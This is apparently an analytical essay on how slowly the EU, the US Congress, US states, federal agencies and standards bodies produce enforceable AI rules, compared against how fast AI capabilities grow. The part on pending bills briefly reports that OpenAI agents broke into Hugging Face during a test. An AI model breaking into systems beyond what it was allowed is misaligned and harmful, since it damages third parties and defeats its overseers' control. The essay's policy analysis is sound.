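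Progress inside Anthropic may also be speeding up. METR estimated that scores on the company's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for public models shows no comparable acceleration across the industry.

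Naam mainly objects to the kind of work that METR tests. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks that their own staff assign. From this data, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while company staff know their own projects and work faster. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which leaves a gap of at least three to four times.

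In METR's November tests, models were also weak at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. The fast doubling times therefore apply best to tasks with a clear test of success. Breaking into a computer system is such a task, so AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is probably improving at a rate closer to AISI's estimates than to the slower progress Naam finds in office work.

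## How long do legislatures take to pass AI laws?

The European Union took a little over three years to pass its AI Act, and the Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until two years after that. If AI time horizons double every four months, they double nine times in three years. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, while California passed a much narrower one in under nine months. Most of the difference in speed comes from how many people have to agree on a law and how much work the law leaves for later.

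### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

For most EU laws, the Commission proposes a text, and the Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from all three then work out a common version, which the Parliament and the Council must both approve.

| Step in the AI Act | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | |
| Council position | 6 December 2022 | 594 |
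| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | 190 |
| Political deal | 8 December 2023 | 177 |
| Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 237 |
| Duties for general-purpose models applicable | 2 August 2025 | 366 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 365 |

These steps took 1,929 days, or about five years and three months. Passing the Act and bringing it into force took 1,198 of those days, and about half of that time passed before the Council agreed on a position. The Parliament worked on its own position in parallel, so the 190 days in the table are only the extra time it needed after the Council had finished. After the political deal, lawyers and translators had to finish the text, and both institutions had to vote on it.

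R is longer still, because the Commission set out its concerns in a white paper in February 2020, more than six years before its enforcement powers began.

The AI Act was slow even by EU standards. It took 38 months from proposal to signature, while laws agreed at first reading, as it was, took about 18 months on average, according to the European Parliament's activity report for 2014 to 2019. The comparison is a little unfair because the average covers an earlier parliamentary term and includes many short amendments to existing laws, whereas the AI Act created a new field of regulation with 113 articles.

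### What ChatGPT did to the text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. The Council's text mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, according to Verfassungsblog. The Parliament had six more months, and used them to write requirements for "foundation models", its term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

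Member states were still divided over general-purpose AI models in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation and industry lobbied to keep the models out of the EU AI Act. The deal reached that December set two levels of duty for providers. All must document their general-purpose models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations.

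Legislators agreed on these AI Act duties 373 days after ChatGPT's release. The duties began to apply after 976 days and became enforceable after 1,341. A new bill started in December 2022 would probably have taken longer, because the AI Act already had negotiators, committees and a timetable by then.

A faster procedure would have made the EU's AI Act worse. Had the Act taken the average 18 months, the institutions would have signed it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, with little in it about general-purpose models. They would then have needed a second law to add duties for those models. The timing was lucky, since nobody delayed the Act to wait for better evidence, and a different delay could just as easily have ended before ChatGPT came out.

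The deal fixed the Act's main duties in December 2023, and after that legislators could no longer easily change what the Act required. It took 968 days from the deal until the Commission could enforce those duties. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023, time horizons doubled about seven times in that period. Some of the time went into useful preparation, including a code of practice that shows developers one way to comply.

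### The 2026 Omnibus

The Act's longest delay is for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or school examinations, or built into regulated products like medical devices. Under the original Act, the duties for listed uses would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from a year later. The harmonised standards that companies would use to comply were late, so on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

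The Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. If there are no further delays, the high-risk duties will start to apply about 6.6 and 7.3 years after the Commission's original proposal.

The amendments passed quickly. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the date of entry into force, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The original Act took almost five times as long. The deadline helped, since missing it would have left companies with duties they had no agreed technical way to meet. The amendments were also easier to agree on, because postponing a duty places no new burden on companies.

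But the Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies 378 days after the Omnibus was proposed. EU legislators can therefore impose a new duty in about a year when the harm is specific and few people defend the conduct, but frontier safety rules rarely meet either condition.

### Where bills stall in Congress

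Congress had passed some narrow AI laws by October 2026 but none on frontier safety, although CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that month that it had yet to pass a federal AI law. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, took 335 days from its first introduction in June 2024 to President Trump's signature. Online platforms then had a year to set up a removal process, which brought the total to 700 days. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research, took 295 days and became law as part of the annual defence bill.

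Durations like these cover only the bills that became law. Congress enacts a few per cent of the bills its members introduce, and any bill that hasn't passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Most bills never leave committee. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two representatives split the draft up. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by 17 September the full House had not voted on any of them.

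The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. The text changed substantively in that time. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The July bill's definition does, so it excludes harm that builds up over many smaller incidents.

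A bill can stay in committee for much longer than seven weeks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a committee in May 2025 and still had not had a markup about 18 months later, in late November 2026. A markup is the meeting at which members amend and vote on a text.

A bill that clears committee can still fail if time runs out or party leaders block it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the House had one week in September to act before it broke until after the November midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson, who strongly influences which bills reach the House floor, said that AI companies "can self-police". According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), neither party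 had settled on a plan, and the second-ranking Senate Republican, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote.

A bill can skip most of the Senate's procedure if no senator objects, so this shortcut suits small, uncontroversial measures. Otherwise, it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and force a vote. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy planned to try the shortcut on 16 September with a bill requiring AI companies to maintain their own "kill switch". Kennedy thought a fuller AI bill would be impossible before the elections and unlikely in the weeks after them.

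Much of the disagreement over the FRONTIER Act concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have preempted state rules on AI development for three years, and a Democratic commission on AI in the House opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one national standard instead of 50. Opponents worry that states would lose the ability to respond while Congress does nothing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

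Opponents of preemption have since made progress. Trahan's revised version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might advance it without Obernolte, so the bill may lose its main Republican supporter if the dispute is resolved in the opponents' favor.

The elections may shorten some of these steps. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump has dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as a "hoax" and opposes restrictions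 on the industry. Any frontier AI law before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

Committees could also slow the new majority. Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. A new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. It could help members understand an incident sooner, but it cannot schedule a vote.

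### The bills pending in December 2026

Four frontier AI bills show how much more delay could follow a successful vote. The last column below assumes that time horizons double every four months, and the FRONTIER row assumes that the bill's time periods start at enactment.

| Bill | Stage on 4 December 2026 | Timing set by the bill | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July, in committee | Rules due 90 days after enactment | 1.7 times |
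| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced 23 July, in committee | Three sets of rules due in 180 days | 2.8 times |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft text released 2 December | Most measures start after 18 months | 23 times |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced that week | Approval needed before each release | Depends on the length of each review |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the narrowest of the bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote it to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Companies would have 15 days to report such incidents, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Lieu has argued that Congress could pass the bill before January.

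The bill is so narrow, though, that it might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A few more weeks of drafting could have been worthwhile.

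The FRONTIER Act would set up a new office in the Commerce Department and give it 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, criteria for deciding when a changed model or plan needs new scrutiny, and rules for licensing private organisations to assess the largest developers. Once this system was running, a licensed assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend work on the model with a provisional order that expires after 45 days, or a final order that expires after 90.

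With these orders, some of the deliberation happens after the decision. In urgent cases, the Secretary could act before notifying the developer, but the developer could then demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Extending a final order would require a new finding of danger. Because the orders expire, a mistaken one is easier to correct than a permanent ban.

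The bill would also let any federal official restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency section. CNA reports that under a draft Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to get a model suspended. This adds a safeguard against misuse but also another step.

The SAFE AI Act has the longest delay and the strongest measures. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November while still asking experts for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed 13 days later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a system in which government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies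 use them, even internally. This would partly address the gap between internal and public models.

Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem. At the recent rate of one flagship model every 29 days, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about 19 more in that time. If Congress passed the bill on the last day of its current term, most of the measures would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but during the delay the government would have no standards in force to keep problems from becoming emergencies.

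Some delay is probably unavoidable for such a system, whatever date Congress writes into the law. The evaluators would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's small testing centre, which would need time to place qualified staff inside several companies.

Unlike the other bills, the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability, and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. This could lengthen W instead of shortening R, giving slower institutions more time, but only after the power had taken effect.

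The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so no such model could reach the market while officials were still considering it. The revised FRONTIER Act is weaker in this respect because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### California, New York and Illinois

Several state legislatures have acted while Congress has not. Their laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

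| State bill | Introduced | Signed | Duty applicable | Time from introduction to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 legislative term | By September 2026 | Audits from 2028 | At least 17 months |
| California SB 813 | February 2025 | | | No known duty after 21 months |

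Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives the dates on which the three enacted laws apply. The Illinois figure is a minimum. Trahan's office already listed SB 315 among existing state statutes in July 2026, at least 17 months before the first annual audits in 2028. That interval does not include the bill's time in the legislature.

SB 53 was the fastest of the four. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it 265 days later, and its duties took effect 94 days after he signed it. Wiener did not add the central part of the law, its main transparency duties, until July, less than six months before they took effect.

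This speed depended on the failure of an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Wiener had introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they didn't. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked experts to advise on a replacement. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to put a legal duty into effect, about as long as New York. The veto delayed the law by a year but gave legislators a much better idea of what the governor would accept.

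California also asked for less than the EU did. A company can publish its own safety framework without waiting for a regulator to write detailed standards, so a 94-day transition was feasible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written more than a year after the law passed, argues that the state's remaining decisions about how to apply the law will influence AI policy well beyond California.

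New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, with the main duties taking effect more than a year later. The legislature accounted for only about a seventh of the 22 months from introduction to effect, so a faster vote would have made little difference.

Some state bills also move slowly. In SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed that California approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, in return for some legal protection. Tam's list of state frontier laws doesn't include the bill, and even if the governor had signed it in autumn 2026, its duties would normally have begun only in January 2027. In Utah, Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports in 2026 and intends to bring it back in the next session.

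Whether the states or the EU acted faster depends on the start and end points used. California's SB 53 took 12 months from introduction to the date its duties applied, while the EU took 51 months from its proposal to the first duties on general-purpose models. The EU's duties still applied first, in August 2025, five months before California's. But California could enforce its law as soon as the duties applied, while the Commission had to wait another year, so California finished seven months earlier by the definition of R. Neither had a binding, enforceable rule on frontier models until more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

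### Do crises speed legislatures up?

Legislatures can act much faster after a disaster. Three US laws are the usual examples, but they required very different things.

| Law | Crisis | Enacted | Days from crisis | Days from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | 3 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Lehman Brothers' failure, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 | 574 |
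| Dodd-Frank Act | The same | 21 July 2010 | 674 | 231 |

The last column shows how misleading it can be to count from a bill's introduction. Members of Congress negotiated the Patriot Act for weeks before they introduced the final bill, which was signed three days later. The Senate inserted the bank rescue into a mental health insurance bill introduced in March 2007, so a response that took 18 days appears to have taken 574.

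Both fast laws mainly gave the government new powers or money. The Patriot Act expanded surveillance and other investigative powers, and the bank rescue let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion. Officials could start using these powers without first writing detailed rules for thousands of companies. They had also done some of the work already. The Justice Department had sought several of the surveillance powers in earlier years, and Treasury staff had prepared a bank rescue plan in April 2008.

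Even so, the House rejected the first version of the rescue on 29 September and approved a revised one four days later, after a steep fall in share prices. The president and the leaders of both parties supported the rescue throughout, which matters when comparing it with AI legislation.

Dodd-Frank responded to the same crisis and took 37 times as long. It imposed lasting duties on financial companies, and Congress left much of the detail to regulators. One of its best-known parts, the Volcker Rule, limits banks' speculation with their own money. Regulators finished the rule in December 2013, and banks had to comply from July 2015, almost seven years after Lehman failed and long after the pressure of the crisis had faded.

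Congress had limited time to examine the Patriot Act before passing it, so it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After reviewing them, it made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006. An expiry date forces legislators to look at a measure again, but agencies that have come to rely on a power will argue for keeping it.

The attack on Hugging Face has so far led to bills but no law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee 134 days after its introduction. Congress passed the Patriot Act within a third of that time after the September 11 attacks, but those attacks had killed thousands of people, and hardly anyone in Washington disputed the need to act. In 2026, both the president and the Speaker questioned whether the danger from AI was real.

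A more destructive incident could change that. The emergency power to halt a model would then be the part of the pending bills most likely to pass within weeks, because it resembles the laws of 2001 and 2008 and its text already exists. The bills' safety standards, audits and licences are more like Dodd-Frank, and a crisis would probably speed them up less.

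## How long do regulations and technical standards take?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules. Agencies rarely write rules that fast. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules from start to finish in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The fastest took about eight months, and the average was just over four years. Technical standards, which turn general legal duties into requirements that a company can test, are often no faster.

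### From a statute to a binding rule

Most important federal rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final rule. The work begins well before the draft. A statute, a petition or the agency's own research may prompt it, and officials gather evidence, outline options and ask managers for approval. Officials told GAO that this phase has no set length and is sometimes a major part of the process. A mandate from Congress doesn't guarantee a prompt start. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* measured the wait between 20 congressional mandates and the aviation regulator's first step as a separate delay.

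Economists, lawyers and technical staff then write the proposed rule and estimate its costs, benefits and effects on small businesses. If the rule is significant, most agencies must send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. OIRA generally has 90 days to review it.

Once the agency publishes the proposal, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. The work that follows takes much longer, because the agency must respond to every significant objection, revise the rule and its analyses, and often go through OIRA review again. Officials at the Department of Transportation estimated that these steps take about 18 months after the comment period ends.

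A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike the rule down as arbitrary or unlawful. Agencies expect these lawsuits, so they spend part of the earlier phases collecting evidence that will hold up in court.

OIRA's formal review takes up a small share of rulemaking time, though critics often blame OIRA for delays. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) calculates that the review took between 3% and 9% of the total time for economically significant rules in the five years examined. That figure excludes any informal negotiation before an agency submits its draft.

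GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examines how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets standards. Courts require OSHA to show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and afford it. Its staff visit worksites to collect evidence, but they generally need the employer's permission. If they need an industry survey, designing it and getting White House approval takes at least a year. Consulting a panel of small businesses takes several more months, and OSHA also holds public hearings at which opponents may cross-examine witnesses. A regulator of frontier models would have similar trouble collecting evidence if it needed a developer's permission to examine unreleased systems.

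### How long rulemaking takes

For its 2009 study, GAO randomly chose two significant rules from each of eight offices in four agencies. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission took just over a year on average, while those from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took seven years. The overall median was about 3.4 years, and a few very long cases raised the average. Across the 16 rules, about 62% of the time passed before the agency published its proposal.

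GAO's 2012 study covered all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. The standards took 93 months on average, including 39 months after the proposal. The nine with time frames set by Congress or the courts averaged 55 months, compared with about 100 for the rest. Deadlines therefore seem to speed up the process, although Congress also exempted OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine. Even 55 months is about nine times as long as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

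The fastest OSHA standard took 15 months. It updated the exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, and a federal court later struck it down because OSHA had not assessed each chemical separately. An ergonomics standard took more than eight years, and Congress annulled it about four months after OSHA issued it.

GAO's averages include only finished standards, so they understate how long an agency can take. OSHA began working on a standard for silica dust in 1997, was still working on it when GAO reported in 2012, and issued the final rule in 2016.

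Other research is more favourable to rulemaking. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) tested the ossification thesis, also endorsed by Marchant, which blames slow rulemaking on requirements that courts, presidents and Congress have added since the mid-1970s. Using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, it found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, though this effect might weaken or reverse for proposals that had been pending for a long time.

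In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years before 1976 with the years after and found mixed and fairly weak evidence for ossification. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found that state agencies also issue many rules, although leaders may judge their own agencies favorably.

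| Rules studied | When the clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 significant rules from four agencies, 2006–2008 | The agency's estimate of when work began | Average just over 4 years |
| 58 significant OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of the work | Average 93 months |
| Rules from all active federal agencies, 1983–2006 | Publication of the proposal | Ossification thesis largely disconfirmed |
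| All Interior Department rules, 1950–1990 | Publication of the proposal | Mixed, fairly weak evidence of ossification |

These results conflict less than they appear to. GAO selected significant rules, while the Yackees also counted routine ones, such as the hunting seasons for migratory birds that the Interior Department sets every year. A department can issue hundreds of routine rules on time and still need a decade for a contested one, which would barely affect the average.

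The average also depends heavily on when the count starts. If GAO had counted from the published proposal, as the Yackees did, the average for its 16 rules would have been 1.6 years instead of 4.3. Short estimates in debates about AI often start there too. In a comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, one reader put notice and comment at 12 to 24 months. The same reader guessed that a new AI statute would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, which is plausible given GAO's figures.

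The Yackees also asked whether rulemaking had slowed down, whereas R depends on how long it takes. OSHA's rules took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, with no clear trend. An agency that has always needed four years for a difficult rule has not ossified, but it would still be too slow for many AI risks. If time horizons double every four months, they would double 12 times before the rule was final.

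The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* replies to the Yackees that experts on particular agencies widely believe ossification causes serious problems. Their testimony is good evidence that agencies work too slowly for their missions, but weaker evidence of why. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) notes that a rule can seem stuck in White House review when a dispute inside the agency is actually delaying it. It cites a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. Removing a procedural step might therefore save less time than reformers hope.

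### Interim rules and good cause

An agency can skip the proposal if it has "good cause", meaning that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can then issue an interim final rule, which binds people at once while the agency collects comments and considers changes. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, using good cause or another exception.

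An agency that skips the proposal still has to do the work that comes before it. In GAO's 2009 sample, an FDA rule on ozone-depleting substances took 11 months even though the agency published the proposed and final versions on the same day.

Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, because an agency could otherwise call any rule urgent. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down an interim rule from the Environmental Protection Agency that let manufacturers sell truck engines exceeding a pollution limit if they paid a penalty. The agency mainly wanted to help one company that was running out of emission credits, and the court did not consider that an emergency.

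Even in an emergency, an agency needs authority from Congress. On 5 November 2021, 57 days after President Biden announced the plan, two agencies issued COVID-19 vaccination rules without first taking public comment. One rule covered health-care workers. The other, issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), covered employees of large companies, who could take regular tests instead. Ten weeks later, on 13 January 2022, the Supreme Court let the health-care rule take effect but blocked the large-company rule because it thought OSHA had probably exceeded its powers.

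### Two rules on AI chips

Export controls are a faster route. A 2018 law exempts them from most of the usual court review of agency decisions and from notice and comment, so the Commerce Department doesn't have to show good cause for skipping that step. Since October 2022, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used interim rules to control exports of AI chips, including *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which contains the December 2024 controls.

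A rule that an agency can issue quickly is also easy to abandon. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some AI model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Qazinform's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI chips* reports the Commerce Department's statement that no one had ever enforced it.

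The AI Diffusion Rule formally remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that parts of the rule had restated older BIS guidance, so companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026 as part of a new interim rule.

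The new rule deals with a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies could not freely buy the most advanced US chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres abroad that had bought them. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The limit is roughly the combined performance of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for certain US-headquartered recipients.

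BIS filed the text on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule became binding. Data centres that were already serving the affected customers have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence.

The enactment stage took three days, which is extremely fast, but the full response took much longer. BIS gave a clear official sign of the problem in October 2023, when it asked for public comments on the risks of cloud access, and the new rule came more than three years later. The law did not require notice and comment, so that process can't explain the delay.

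The decision stage took the longest. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. BIS (2026) announced the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

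This history creates a legal risk, because a company challenging the rule could argue that BIS had thought it needed a new statute. The 2018 law limits ordinary lawsuits over procedure, but a court may still hear a claim that an agency has exceeded its powers. Congress could settle the matter, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers are considering a permanent ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips in the annual defence bill.

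### How ISO and IEC write standards

Many technical standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Experts draft the standards, but the national bodies vote on whether each one goes ahead. A joint ISO/IEC committee called SC 42 has handled AI since 2018.

| Stage | What happens | Usual voting or comment period |
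|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to begin | Up to 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | None |
| Committee | National bodies comment until they reach consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies hold a final yes-or-no vote | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | None |

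ISO says a standard usually takes about three years. The voting and comment periods add up to only about 40 weeks if there is one short committee round, so most of the time goes into drafting and settling objections. The committee can skip the approval vote if the enquiry produces no technical changes, but that saves only about two months.

ISO/IEC's "AI risk management standard" took longer than usual to develop. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites Chris Meserole's complaint that the standard took four to five years, which was far too long. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers.

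ITU doesn't give the standard's number, but it is most likely ISO/IEC 23894, *Guidance on risk management*. ISO and IEC published it in February 2023, four years and ten months after SC 42 first met. The better-known ISO/IEC 42001 is less likely, because it covers management systems for AI as a whole and came out in December 2023.

Following either standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO/IEC 23894 only offers guidance, so its publication did not end R.

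### The European standards for the AI Act

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives products following it a legal presumption of compliance with EU law. The European Commission requests the standard, and the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write it. National bodies then comment and vote in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. Even after CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the presumption begins only once the Commission has checked it and listed it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

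CEN and CENELEC created a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. Legislators had not yet agreed on the AI Act, so the committee spent its first months working towards requirements that could still change.

JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline and then a later target of August 2025. Its first draft under the request, on quality management, reached public enquiry on 30 October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. That month, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures that let delayed standards skip the second vote and be published after a successful enquiry. They also assigned small groups of experts to finish the slowest drafts. Their new target was the last quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after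 the Commission's request, which had originally allowed less than two.

The delay is partly because many of the committee's experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, and because they must reach consensus across dozens of countries. The subject is also unusually hard to standardise, because engineers have much less experience testing whether software threatens a fundamental right than testing whether a machine is electrically safe. JTC 21 couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the AI Act protects the people a system affects.

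The delay in the standards led to a delay in the law itself when the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. If CEN and CENELEC meet their latest target, companies will have about a year to apply the standards before the first of those duties take effect in December 2027.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced its framework much faster. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for public input in July 2021 and released a concept paper that December. It published a first draft in March 2022, a second in August 2022 and the final framework on 26 January 2023. The process took 755 days, 25 more than Congress had allowed.

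NIST still consulted widely, through workshops and several rounds of comments, but it could settle disagreements itself and did not need a vote among national bodies. Companies also have less reason to dispute the wording of a voluntary text, since nobody can fine them for ignoring it.

Even so, the technology changed before NIST finished. OpenAI released ChatGPT 57 days before the framework came out, too late for NIST to write much about generative AI. President Biden ordered a supplement in October 2023. NIST published it as the *Generative AI Profile* 270 days later, in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's release.

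The supplement gained some legal force in January 2026, five years after Congress gave NIST its original task. Since then, a company in Texas has had a defence under the state's AI law if it substantially complies with the supplement and discovers a violation through its own internal review.

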